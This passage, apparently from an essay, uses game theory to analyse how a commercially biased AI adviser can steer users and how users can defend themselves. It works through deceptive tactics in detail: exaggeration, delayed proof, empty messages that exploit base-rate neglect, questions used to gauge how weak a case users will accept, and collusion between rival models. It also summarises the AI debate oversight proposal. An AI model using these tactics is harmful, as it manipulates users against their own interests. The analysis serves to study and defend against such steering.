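In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) applied the idea to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the assistant wants the user to buy b more cover than the ideal amount θ. With b = 0.1, the user can learn from a single message only whether θ is below or above 0.3, so the user's average loss is 0.0308.

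In Krishna and Morgan's version, the conversation goes as follows:

1. The assistant says whether θ is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the user buys 0.1 and the conversation ends.
2. If it is above, they hold a jointly controlled lottery. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends there, and the user buys 0.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and 1.
3. Otherwise the assistant says whether θ is below or above 0.4, and the user buys 0.3 or 0.7.

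Without the lottery, this would be an ordinary division into three intervals, which is impossible at this bias. When θ is just below 0.2, the assistant wants the user to buy about 0.3. It could get this by claiming that θ is above 0.2 and then that it is below 0.4. The lottery makes the claim risky, because the user may end up buying 0.6. When θ is exactly 0.2, the honest answer leads to 0.1 and costs the assistant (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The exaggeration costs it nothing if the conversation continues and (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if it stops. The two are equal when

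0.09 × p = 0.04, and therefore p = 4/9

The user's average loss falls by less than 3%, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The assistant's falls by the same amount, from 0.0408 to 0.0400.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that when the assistant's bias b is at most 1/8, no conversation of any fixed length does better than the two-round conversation. The two-round conversation reduces the user's loss to b(1 − b)/3, and even a neutral mediator who hears the assistant's report in private and then makes a recommendation can't reduce it further.

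For larger biases, Krishna and Morgan use a different plan, in which the assistant first says whether θ is moderate or extreme. At a bias of 1/4, where a single message conveys nothing, a nearly optimal version has the assistant say whether θ is between 0.08 and 0.968. If it is, the user buys 0.524. If not, a lottery ends the conversation with probability 0.55, in which case the user buys 0.31, the average of the extreme amounts. Otherwise, the assistant says whether θ is low or high, and the user buys 0.04 or 0.984 accordingly. This plan reduces the user's loss by about a sixth.

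| Bias | User's loss, one message | User's loss, two rounds | User's loss, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0255 | 0.0255 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 |

Two rounds can improve on one for biases b up to 1/√8, or about 0.35, except at isolated values such as 1/8, where a single message already does as well as a mediator. The limit comes from the case where the moderate range covers almost everything. To keep the assistant honest at both ends, the lottery must then stop the conversation with probability 4b²/(1 − 4b²), which reaches 1 at b = 1/√8. Nobody has found an informative conversation for larger biases, and for biases of 1/2 or more, even a mediator doesn't help.

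Further rounds add very little. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studies conversations in which the assistant has two possible messages at each step, one of which ends the talk. It finds that, for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each extra round improves on the best shorter conversation of this kind. But the improvement from two rounds to infinitely many is at most about 0.00003.

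Even the small gains from a second round depend on the parties' ability to stop. With a bias of 0.1, if the lottery ends the conversation, the user knows only that θ is above 0.2, and both parties would expect to gain from another message. If the assistant were always available, the user would probably ask again. An assistant that expected this could exaggerate without risk, so its first answer would no longer be credible. The user may therefore learn less when they can always ask another question.

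### Delaying the proof

Extra rounds have larger effects when the assistant has evidence. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) gives an example with two equally likely states and five options, which could be five ways of dividing a budget between fire and flood cover. Only the assistant knows which risk the user faces, and it can prove which one it is. The first number in each cell is the assistant's payoff and the second is the user's.

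| | All fire | Mostly fire | Even split | Mostly flood | All flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User faces flood | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
| User faces fire | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 0 |

Without advice, the user chooses the even split, which is the worst option for the assistant. Unproven claims don't help, however many rounds there are, because in each state the assistant would rather send the message meant for the other state.

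If the assistant can send one message with proof attached, it can prove the truth at once. The user then gets 10, and the assistant gets 2 if the risk is flood and 1 if it is fire. This is an equilibrium if the user responds to silence by choosing the even split. The assistant prefers another equilibrium, in which it proves a flood risk one time in three and otherwise stays silent. After silence, the user believes the probability of flood is 2/5, and is therefore indifferent between the even split and mostly fire cover. If the user then picks mostly fire cover two times in three, the assistant gets 2 whether the risk is flood or fire. The user's average falls to 7.5.

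With more rounds, the assistant can get 3 in either state:

1. It names a risk without proof, and names the right one three times in four.
2. If it says "fire", the user chooses mostly fire cover.
3. If it says "flood", they hold a lottery with even odds. On heads, the user chooses mostly flood cover. On tails, the assistant proves which risk it is, and the user spends the whole budget on that one.

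Saying "fire" gives the assistant a payoff of 3 whether the risk is fire or flood. Saying "flood" gives it 4 or 2 if the risk is flood, and 5 or 1 if the risk is fire. The average is 3 in both cases, so the assistant has no reason to depart from the plan at the first step. If it refused to show the proof after tails, the user would choose the even split and the assistant would get nothing.

| | Assistant, if flood | Assistant, if fire | User, on average |
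|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Immediate proof | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Assistant's preferred equilibrium with one message | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Delayed proof | 3 | 3 | 8.31 |

The assistant gains from the delay because the user sees the proof only a quarter of the time and otherwise hedges, which the assistant prefers to either full cover or an even split. Delay leaves the user 1.69 worse off than immediate proof would, but 0.81 better off than the one-message equilibrium that the assistant prefers. A user who could credibly threaten to take the even split unless shown the proof immediately would not need the extra rounds.

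### Messages with no information in them

The proof that one round is enough under commitment assumed that the user applies Bayes' rule. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, asks which other ways of updating have the same property. One widely used rule, due to the economist David Grether, is easiest to write in terms of odds, the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is:

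new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message when A is better divided by its probability when B is better. Under Bayes' rule, α = β = 1. If β is below 1, the user gives the message too little weight. If α is below 1, the user gives too little weight to what they believed before, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

Suppose two messages have likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂. A user with prior odds o who processes them together ends up with odds of

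o^α × (L₁ × L₂)^β

but if they process them one at a time, the result is

(o^α × L₁^β)^α × L₂^β

An updating rule is divisible if messages lead to the same belief whether they arrive together or one at a time. This is always true if α = 1, whatever β is, but otherwise the two beliefs generally differ. Kobayashi proves that, under some technical conditions, a persuader does equally well with one round and with two in every decision problem exactly when the decider's rule is divisible. So a user can misjudge every message and still be no easier to persuade over several rounds than in one.

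With base-rate neglect, the assistant can change the user's mind without telling them anything. An empty message is equally likely in both states, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the new odds are simply the old odds to the power α. In the running example, the odds start at 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. With α = 1/2, each empty message replaces them by their square root:

3/7 → 0.65 → 0.81 → 0.90 → …

The odds approach 1, a probability of one half, at which the user becomes willing to buy A. The assistant then needs only a very weak recommendation. If it always recommends A when A is better, and recommends it with probability q when B is better, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1/q. With β = 1, the user buys A as long as q is at most the square root of the current odds.

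| Empty messages before the recommendation | User's odds at that point | How often the user buys A | How often the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Without advice, this user would be right 70% of the time. Even a single recommendation harms the user, who neglects the base rate when weighing it, and each uninformative round adds to the harm. After enough such rounds, the assistant almost always sells A, however unlikely A was at the start to be the better policy.

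Kobayashi calls such outcomes extreme and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different updating rule. A person who hears "let me look into that" twenty times probably would not come to think that both policies are equally likely to be better. More plausibly, a user may gradually forget during a long conversation about the merits of policy A that it suits only three people in ten. If so, recalling that figure just before deciding would undo the effect of the earlier rounds, but not the neglect at the last step.

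Other mistakes make the user less vulnerable. If α is above 1, the user gives the prior too much weight, and empty messages push the odds away from 1. The assistant avoids sending them, and in this example it gets the same payoff from two steps as from one.

The answer is less obvious for the cautious user discussed earlier, whose belief moves only part of the way to the correct posterior. Empty messages have no effect on this user, but the updating rule isn't divisible, and Kobayashi shows that in some decision problems the persuader gains from a second step. The running example is one of them. When the user moves half as far as they should, a single recommendation sells A 43% of the time. The assistant can raise this to at least 44% by first reporting whether a favourable sign has appeared, which happens whenever A is better and half the time when B is, and then making a recommendation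 that depends on that report. Part of the gain comes from users who are told there was no favourable sign. The sign's absence proves that B is better, but these users still give A a probability of 0.15, so the assistant can occasionally sell them A.

### Honest parties who want to agree

In all these cases, the number of rounds matters because the assistant and the user want different things. More rounds can also help when both parties are honest. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

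Exchanging estimates is one way for the user and the assistant to reach agreement, though the theorem doesn't specify a method. Suppose there are six equally likely situations, and policy A is better in situations 3 and 4. The user can tell only whether the situation is in 1–4 or 5–6, and an honest assistant can tell only whether it is in 1–3 or 4–6. The actual situation is 1.

1. The assistant says the probability that A is better is 1/3. It would say this in every situation, so the user learns nothing.
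2. The user says 1/2, which tells the assistant that the situation is not 5 or 6.
3. The assistant says 1/3 again. In situation 4 it would now be certain that A is better, so the user can rule that out and lowers their own estimate to 1/3.

The user started out indifferent between the two policies and now correctly chooses B. The assistant's second statement repeated its first, but it carried information because of what the user had said in between.

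Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much exchange such agreement takes. In this model, N parties, who may be people or AI systems, have to bring their estimates on M objectives to within ε of each other, except with a small probability δ. They may start with different priors. There are cases in which any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

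M × N² × log(1/ε)

For one user and one assistant, ten times as many objectives therefore require at least ten times as many bits in the worst case. Greater precision raises this lower bound more slowly, by only a fixed amount per objective each time the tolerance ε halves.

Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds. Up to a constant factor, the number of messages it needs is at most

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

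Here D is the largest number of possible states for any objective. The first term is the communication needed to reach a common prior. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a user allow over a million states, so this term can be very large. For one natural class of methods, in which no single bit can shift beliefs by much, Nayebi shows that parties with different priors need communication proportional to D in the worst case. Parties who share a prior from the start avoid this communication. The upper bound stays the same if they announce only whether their estimates are high, medium or low.

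These results describe the best case, because everyone reports truthfully. An assistant that earns a commission on A would not do so. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two honest parties with the same mistaken prior can quickly agree and both be wrong.

### Who controls what each round adds

In practice, the number of rounds probably matters less than who controls what the assistant learns, and the user can gain much by controlling it. In the example with a bias of 0.1, suppose the assistant can learn only which quarter of the range θ lies in. If θ is in the lowest quarter, the honest answer leads the user to buy 0.125, and claiming the second quarter leads them to buy 0.375. On average the assistant would like them to buy 0.225, which is closer to 0.125, so it tells the truth. The user's loss is then 0.0052, compared with 0.0300 in the best conversation with an assistant that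 knows θ exactly.

*Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) extends this to several rounds. In each round, the user chooses a test, only the assistant sees the result, and the assistant reports on it before the user chooses the next test. Ivanov finds a sequence of tests that refines the assistant's information step by step and keeps the assistant honest throughout. Someone who can't interpret a surveyor's report on their home could try something similar by showing the assistant one part at a time, but this would not work if the assistant already had the whole report.

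Extra rounds can harm the user when the assistant asks the questions. Suppose half of all users will buy policy A if it is at least 50% likely to be the better policy, while the other half, who would find it costly to cancel, need 70%. An assistant that commits to a recommendation scheme but can't tell the two groups apart does best to meet the 70% threshold. Its recommendations of A are then right 70% of the time, everybody follows them, and it sells A 43% of the time. The less cautious users choose the better policy 87% of the time, although they would have followed much less reliable advice.

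If the assistant first asks users how sure they need to be, and they answer truthfully, it can give the less cautious ones the 60% scheme instead. Their accuracy drops to 70%, the same as without advice. A user who expected this would claim to be cautious, which would make the question useless to the assistant. But the question sounds like an attempt to help, and many users would answer it truthfully, just as they would if the assistant asked whether they lived in a basement flat. Knowing about the flat could improve the advice, but the assistant can use the answer about caution only to work out how weak a case it can get away with.

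## Whether competition or the user's own rules can prevent steering

A user who distrusts an assistant can consult a rival assistant with different interests, or decide beforehand what would convince them. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both defences, and each works only under conditions a user would find hard to check.

### Advisers with opposing biases

Collina and colleagues prove that a user can get honest advice from a group of assistants even if none of them would give it alone. Their main assumption, which they call market alignment, is that some weighted mix of the assistants' utilities is close to the user's own. Write u(a, y) for what option a is worth to the user in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for what it is worth to assistant i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every option and every state

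−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

The number ε measures how far the best mix is from the user's utility.

Suppose a doctor who consults language models with commercial sponsors must prescribe drug A or drug B. Drug A is better for 30% of patients, and only the models can identify these patients. The doctor gets 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each drug's maker has its own model, which gets 1 when the patient receives the right drug, plus 2 when the patient receives the maker's drug.

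| | A is better, doctor prescribes A | A is better, doctor prescribes B | B is better, doctor prescribes A | B is better, doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A's model | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B's model | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the two models | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A's model always gets higher utility when the doctor prescribes A, and B's model always gets higher utility when she prescribes B. But the average of their utilities is the doctor's utility plus 1, so the assumption holds with ε = 0.

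If the doctor consulted only A's model, it would use the 60% scheme from the insurance example. If she consulted only B's model, it would provide no information, because she prescribes B anyway. Either way, she would be right 70% of the time. Neither outcome is stable when she consults both models.

| What the doctor learns | How often she is right | How often she prescribes A | Payoff of A's model | Payoff of B's model |
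|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| A's model uses the 60% scheme, B's model is silent | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The truth | 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If both models are silent, A's model gains by revealing the truth. If A's model uses its scheme, B's model gains by revealing the truth. The same holds for any other way of keeping the doctor partly in the dark. Let r be how often she is right and s how often she prescribes A. If neither model wants to reveal everything, then

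r + 2s ≥ 1.6 and r + 2(1 − s) ≥ 2.4

Adding these gives 2r + 2 ≥ 4, so r must be 1. The sales bonuses cancel out because one company loses every prescription that the other gains.

The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no assistant gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use, which gives one inequality per assistant. When each inequality is multiplied by that assistant's weight and the results are added, the assistants' payoffs can be replaced with the user's, with an error of at most ε on each side. So in every equilibrium, the user's payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would provide.

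Adding up the inequalities requires that the user end up making the same choices whichever assistant switches. Collina and colleagues secure this in three ways, which give three theorems:

- A single assistant could tell the user enough to identify the best option. The user then acts on that information, whoever provides it.
- The user follows a simple fixed routine and only needs to learn roughly how good each option is.
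- The user tries out all the assistants and then relies on whichever is most useful. An assistant that switched to the aligned rule would win the user, so the outcome is again the same for all of them. This version needs no assumption beyond market alignment.

The fixed routine in the second theorem has two parts. In every round the user honestly reports how good each option currently looks. At the end, they choose at random, with better options more likely:

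probability of choosing a = exp(λ × estimate for a) / sum over all options b of exp(λ × estimate for b)

With estimates of 0.63 for policy A and 0.37 for policy B and λ = 10, the user picks A 93% of the time. By randomizing in this way, the user loses at most log(number of options)/λ, which is 0.07 here.

This theorem also requires the user's information and the assistants' to be substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Suppose instead that there are two equally common types of flat, and that a policy suits the user only if it covers the type they live in. The assistant knows only which type the policy covers, and the user knows only which type they live in. Both would estimate the chance of a match at one half, so they would agree at once and learn nothing.

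Even with substitutes, the guarantee requires too many rounds to be practical. Suppose there are two options, λ is 10, and the conversation may fail to reach agreement 1% of the time. To keep the loss from poor estimates below about 0.13, the proof requires more than 10²⁴ rounds. Real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

### Why several opinions are not enough

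The user cannot always get the same benefit by combining advice from several biased sources. Collina and colleagues show this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for the correct verdict and 1 for the wrong one. The prosecutor gets nothing from an acquittal, 2 from convicting a guilty defendant and 1 from convicting an innocent one. The defence lawyer gets nothing from a conviction, 2 from acquitting an innocent defendant and 1 from acquitting a guilty one. The two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's.

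Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which leaves the judge indifferent and wins an acquittal if the judge breaks ties that way. The judge hears both lawyers but gets an average payoff of 5/3, the same as from convicting everybody, instead of the 2 that full information would give. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would reveal who was guilty, raising the prosecutor's own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. So the protection comes from the lawyers' reactions to each other, and a user who consults several assistants built without regard to one another may not get it.

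### Tests of the assumption

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of imperfect models come closer to a user's judgements than any one model does. To simulate the user, they told GPT-4.1 mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense would. They had another model reword this instruction in 100 ways and used each version as a separate, slightly misaligned assistant. They did the same for film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with real viewers' average rating as the target.

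| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean squared error, best mix with non-negative weights | about 52% | about 75% |
| Reduction when the weights must also add up to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |
| Assistants with a positive weight in the best non-negative mix | about 18 | about 26 |

These are reductions in squared error relative to the best single assistant. The typical error fell by less, roughly 30% for ETHICS and 50% for MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single assistant. The theorems require only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them.

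A third test used OpinionQA, which contains survey answers from Americans and from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each group of topics, the best weighted mix of models, with no negative weights, consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model did.

These results make the assumption more plausible, but they measure average error, while the theorems require a small error for every option in every state. A mix could match the user on nearly all questions and still be badly wrong about the one product that every company wants to sell. Rewording an instruction also produces fairly haphazard differences, which tend to cancel out, but differences caused by commercial interests may not.

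Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six assistants. Each assistant began with the scheme it would use if it were the only assistant, and the user chose the most useful scheme. The other assistants then took turns offering schemes that were better for both themselves and the user, until none could find one. The user never did worse than the theory guarantees, and in some cases the worst equilibrium gave exactly the guaranteed amount. In most of the games, going from one assistant to two helped the user a good deal.

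### Shared bias and collusion

If every assistant's errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group will satisfy the assumption. Collina and colleagues show that, with |A| options and |Y| states, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of assistants is more than

ln(2|A||Y| / δ) / (2ε²)

With two options, two states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 254 assistants are enough, and far fewer might be. But this assumes the assistants are independent, which is a strong assumption for models that learn from much the same data. If they share a bias, adding more of them moves the average toward the biased view rather than the user's.

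Suppose all the insurance assistants get a utility of 1 whenever the user buys policy A, no matter which assistant gave the advice. No mix of their utilities is close to the user's, and ε is at least one half, which makes the guarantee empty. In one equilibrium, every assistant offers the 60% scheme. An assistant that offered more accurate advice would win the user, but it would sell policy A less often, and its utility depends only on whether the user buys that policy.

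The effect of competition depends heavily on who earns the commission. If only the assistant a user chooses is paid, each can win all the users by recommending A slightly less often than its rivals when B is better. The assistants therefore undercut one another until their advice is honest, much as shops compete prices down to cost. Competition then removes a bias that all the assistants share, provided users can tell whose advice is more accurate.

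The assistants could also collude, since an equilibrium rules out only gains that one assistant could make by itself. In the doctor's case, the two models' payoffs add up to 2r + 2, which is highest when she is always right, so they can't both gain by agreeing to mislead her. But suppose A's maker earns a bonus of 6 per sale instead of 2. Market alignment still holds exactly, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The 60% scheme now gives A's model 4.3, compared with 2.8 under the truth, and gives B's model 1.5, compared with 2.4. A's maker could pay B's maker 1.2 to keep B's model silent, and both companies would gain. The theorem doesn't cover such payments, and a doctor who saw two rival products would have no obvious sign of them.

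### Whether assistants would find the equilibrium

The guarantees describe outcomes in equilibrium, which may be hard to reach. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, study persuaders who all know the state and send separate messages at the same time. Their example is a driver registered with two ride-hailing firms. Both firms know where the demand is, but they want to send the driver to different passengers.

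A lone persuader who knows the state can calculate its best scheme efficiently if the possible states and options are listed. Hossain and colleagues prove that when there are two persuaders, finding one's best reply to the other's scheme is NP-hard, and so is finding a reply that comes very close to the best. Each message from the rival leaves the decider with a different belief, so the persuader has to design one scheme that works across many possible beliefs. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also quickly find an equilibrium of any two-player game with finitely many strategies.

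One equilibrium is often easy to find. If the decider has a single best option in each state and the persuaders have enough different messages, they can all reveal the best option, and no one persuader can then change the decider's mind. There may be others. Hossain and colleagues used a neural network to search for equilibria and found some that were better for the persuaders than full revelation, but they checked only that no persuader could gain from a small change. When market alignment holds exactly and every weight is positive, the persuaders can't all prefer another outcome to full revelation, because the weighted sum of their payoffs is already at its maximum when the user knows the truth. It therefore matters more to the user whether a group of assistants meets that condition than how many assistants are in it.

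The hardness results concern the worst cases, and a little arithmetic is enough to find the equilibrium between the doctor's two models. But in larger markets, developers will probably adjust their models by trial and error, and nothing guarantees that they will reach an equilibrium before a user needs advice.

### Serving many users with one model

The models so far have one user, or many users with the same preferences. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the model to users who want different things. They find that the outcome depends on whether a company can give each user a different version of its assistant or must offer everyone the same one.

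Suppose two rival firms face the same choice between A and B, and each is right 70% of the time without advice. Assistant 1 gains 1 when firm 1 chooses correctly but loses 2 when firm 2 does, and assistant 2 has the same payoffs with the firms swapped. If each assistant must give both firms the same advice, honest advice raises both firms' accuracy from 70% to 100%. Assistant 1 then gains 0.3 from firm 1 and loses 0.6 from firm 2, for a net loss of 0.3. Assistant 2 would lose the same amount, so both stay silent and neither firm learns anything. If the assistants can advise the firms separately, assistant 1 tells firm 1 the truth, assistant 2 tells firm 2 the truth, and both firms always choose correctly.

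In general, personalised assistants give every user close to what a perfectly aligned assistant could provide using the information that all the companies share. This requires each company's utility to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's utility to be close to a non-negative mix of the companies' parts for that user. Under the same condition, companies that offer everyone the same assistant can end up in an equilibrium that reveals almost nothing. To rule this out, Collina and colleagues need some further assumptions and the stronger condition that each relevant company's utility is a non-negative mix of its users' utilities. On OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the errors for the stronger condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker one.

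A lone persuader often uses private messages to exploit what it knows about each user, such as how cautious they say they are. With suitable competitors, the same knowledge can help the user, because a rival can win each person over by giving them better advice. Relying on this would be risky when one company knows far more about a user than its rivals do, since the guarantee covers only the information they have in common.

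### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose that two AI systems with exactly opposed goals argue over a question before a human judge, who picks the winner. Each system's only goal is to win, whereas the doctor's models have preferences about which drug she prescribes. The researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. With perfect play, a judge who can check only short arguments could then settle questions far too hard to work out alone. However, a dishonest system may split a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent can't find the faulty one without an impractical amount of computation. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol that lets the honest system win with about as much computation as its opponent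 uses. It works only if small errors in judging the parts don't change the answer to the whole question and the human can judge the simplest parts reliably.

### Deciding what counts as convincing

A user with only one assistant can still choose how to respond to it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, look for the best rule for a listener who can check only part of what a speaker claims. In one example, an employer wants to hire a candidate who did well on average in two earlier jobs, but the employer has time to interview only one of the former employers.

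In the insurance case, suppose policy A has a score for price and a score for cover, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user wants the policy only if the scores add up to at least 1. The assistant knows both scores and always wants a sale, while the user has time to check only one. If the user ignores the assistant, the best they can do is check either score and buy if it is at least 1/2. They will then be wrong a quarter of the time.

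The user does better by telling the assistant, "Show me one score of at least 2/3, and I'll buy." This rule makes three kinds of mistake:

- Both scores are below 2/3, but they add up to 1 or more, so the user turns down a good policy.
- The price score is at least 2/3, but the cover is so poor that the total is below 1.
- The cover score is at least 2/3, but the price is so poor that the total is below 1.

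Each has a probability of 1/18, so the user is wrong one time in six.

To see why the threshold is 2/3, suppose that it is z and that the price score is exactly z. Accepting this score matters only if the cover score is below z, since otherwise the assistant could show the cover score instead. In those cases, the policy is good if the cover score lies between 1 − z and z, and bad if it is below 1 − z. At the best threshold the two are equally likely:

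2z − 1 = 1 − z, and therefore z = 2/3

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better, even one that involves chance. Their proof uses what they call the L-principle, which is easiest to see when each feature is either good or bad and the user wants the policy only if both are good. The assistant can say the same thing about a policy with one good feature as about a policy with two. If the user responds by checking the price, they accept a policy with only a good price, and if they check the cover, they accept one with only good cover. If they refuse, they turn down the policy they want. So the probabilities of a mistake on these three kinds of policy add up to at least 1.

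Chance does help in other problems. Suppose a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but has time to question just one of them. Each witness tells one of three stories, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The judge can ask the suspect's lawyer what both witnesses said, then question one witness at random and release the suspect if the lawyer reported that witness's story correctly. When the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. The judge is wrong in 1/6 of all cases, while any rule that doesn't use chance is wrong in at least 2/9.

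With two features, the user can always keep the probability of a wrong decision to 1/3 or less. If the policy is worth buying with probability δ, a user who always refuses is wrong with probability δ, and one who asks for both scores and checks one at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3 for every δ.

The user may not need to commit to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, when the number of possible cases is finite, there is an equilibrium in which the listener still wants to follow the best rule after hearing the speaker. This makes the user's rule more stable than the assistant's 60% scheme, which the assistant would like to break whenever B is better.

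Announcing a rule can also help a liar work out what to say, as Glazer and Rubinstein assume in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*. An AI assistant could probably search for a lie that fits the rule much more thoroughly than a person could, so a user is safer with a rule that requires evidence.

### Knowing when to stop listening

Evidence alone doesn't protect a user if the assistant can keep producing more of it until the user gives in. Liu and Miao study this problem in *Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) for a user with limited memory. The assistant can't fake or hide a check's result, but it can always choose to run another check. The user can't remember every result. They are in one of m memory states, such as "undecided" or "leaning towards B", and each new result may move them to another.

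Suppose policy A is better with probability 0.3, and each check is right 80% of the time. The user has three memory states, "leaning towards B", "undecided" and "settled on A", and starts out undecided. Each pass moves them one step towards A and each failure one step towards B, until they settle on A and stop listening. The assistant can keep running checks until this happens, and it is certain to happen eventually. The user therefore always buys A and is right only 30% of the time. A user who remembered every result and updated correctly would buy A at most 60% of the time, because the assistant's stopping rule is just another signalling scheme.

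The solution is to make the user settle on B as well. The user starts out undecided and settles on B after the first failure. After a pass, they settle on A half the time and otherwise wait for another check. If the assistant stops while they are undecided, they choose B, so it has no reason to stop. When A is better, each check leads the user to settle on A with probability 0.4 and on B with probability 0.2, so they end up with A two times in three. When B is better, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, and they end up with B eight times in nine. Overall, the user is right with probability

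0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 8/9 ≈ 0.82

Liu and Miao prove that some rule of this form is always at least as good as any other. The rule has two final decisions, and if the checks stop before the user reaches either, the user chooses the option the assistant dislikes. They also show that this protection uses the equivalent of one memory state, because a user who faces a strategic assistant can do exactly as well as a user with one fewer state who receives the checks from a neutral source. With the numbers above, the highest accuracy the user can reach or approach is as follows.

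| Memory states | Assistant decides when to stop | Neutral source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.946 |
| 4 | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.996 |

A user who can keep track of very little loses a lot, while one with a slightly better memory loses almost nothing. A user who writes down how many checks have passed and failed would need hardly any other protection.

A user who follows the best rules can look irrational. Once they have settled on a policy, they ignore all further evidence, even if it is free. With four or more memory states, they also hesitate just before settling and may need many favourable results to take the last step. Two users who follow the same rule and see the same results can settle on opposite policies. Liu and Miao suggest that real people's stubbornness and indecision could be defences against persuaders. The model shows that they could serve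 this purpose, though people may well be stubborn for other reasons.

### Bargaining over the signalling scheme

In the running example, the assistant proposes the 60% scheme and the user accepts or rejects it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that much of the assistant's advantage comes from making the first offer. The assistant's knowledge also matters, but a user who deals with it repeatedly could refuse to follow any recommendations until it offers a more accurate scheme.

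Both sides have something to lose from a refusal. If the user ignores the assistant, the assistant gets 0 and the user gets 0.7. Suppose they agree that the assistant will always recommend A when A is better, and will recommend it with probability q when B is better. The payoffs are then

assistant: 0.3 + 0.7q

user: 1 − 0.7q

If the assistant makes a single final offer, the result is the 60% scheme. If the user makes the final offer, they choose q = 0, which means honest advice.

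The economist John Nash proposed a standard solution for cases where neither side has this advantage, which is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Here the product is

(0.3 + 0.7q) × (0.3 − 0.7q) = 0.09 − 0.49q²

This is largest when q = 0. Both sides then gain 0.3, and the advice is completely honest. The same is true whenever the prior probability that A is better is below one half.

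The user also loses nothing by carrying out a threat to walk away from the 60% scheme, since it is worth no more to them than silence, while the assistant loses all its sales. The user would lose more by refusing a better scheme, so they have the most power when the advice is worst. But a single customer's refusal would hardly matter to a company with millions of users. A large employer or a consumer group would have a better chance of changing the scheme.

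Lin and colleagues used language models to solve such games, after checking the models on problems with known answers. In the long-term persuasion game, the proposer could get at most 2/3, and an equal split gave each side 1/3. When the same side always proposed, OpenAI's o3 model gave that side 0.66 on average over 12 runs. When the sides took turns, the average fell to 0.49. Lin and colleagues take this as support for their view, and the fall is in the direction they predicted, but 0.49 is still about halfway between an equal split and the proposer's maximum. They had told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models solve the game than of how ordinary users would bargain.

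### Refusing what is tempting

Users can also influence an assistant through what they choose to engage with. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) reverses the usual roles by having the user try to steer an algorithm that chooses what to show. The algorithm's objective is to keep the user engaged for as long as possible. The user decides deliberately whether to engage with each item, but how long they stay depends on impulse. One of Shirali's examples is an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations.

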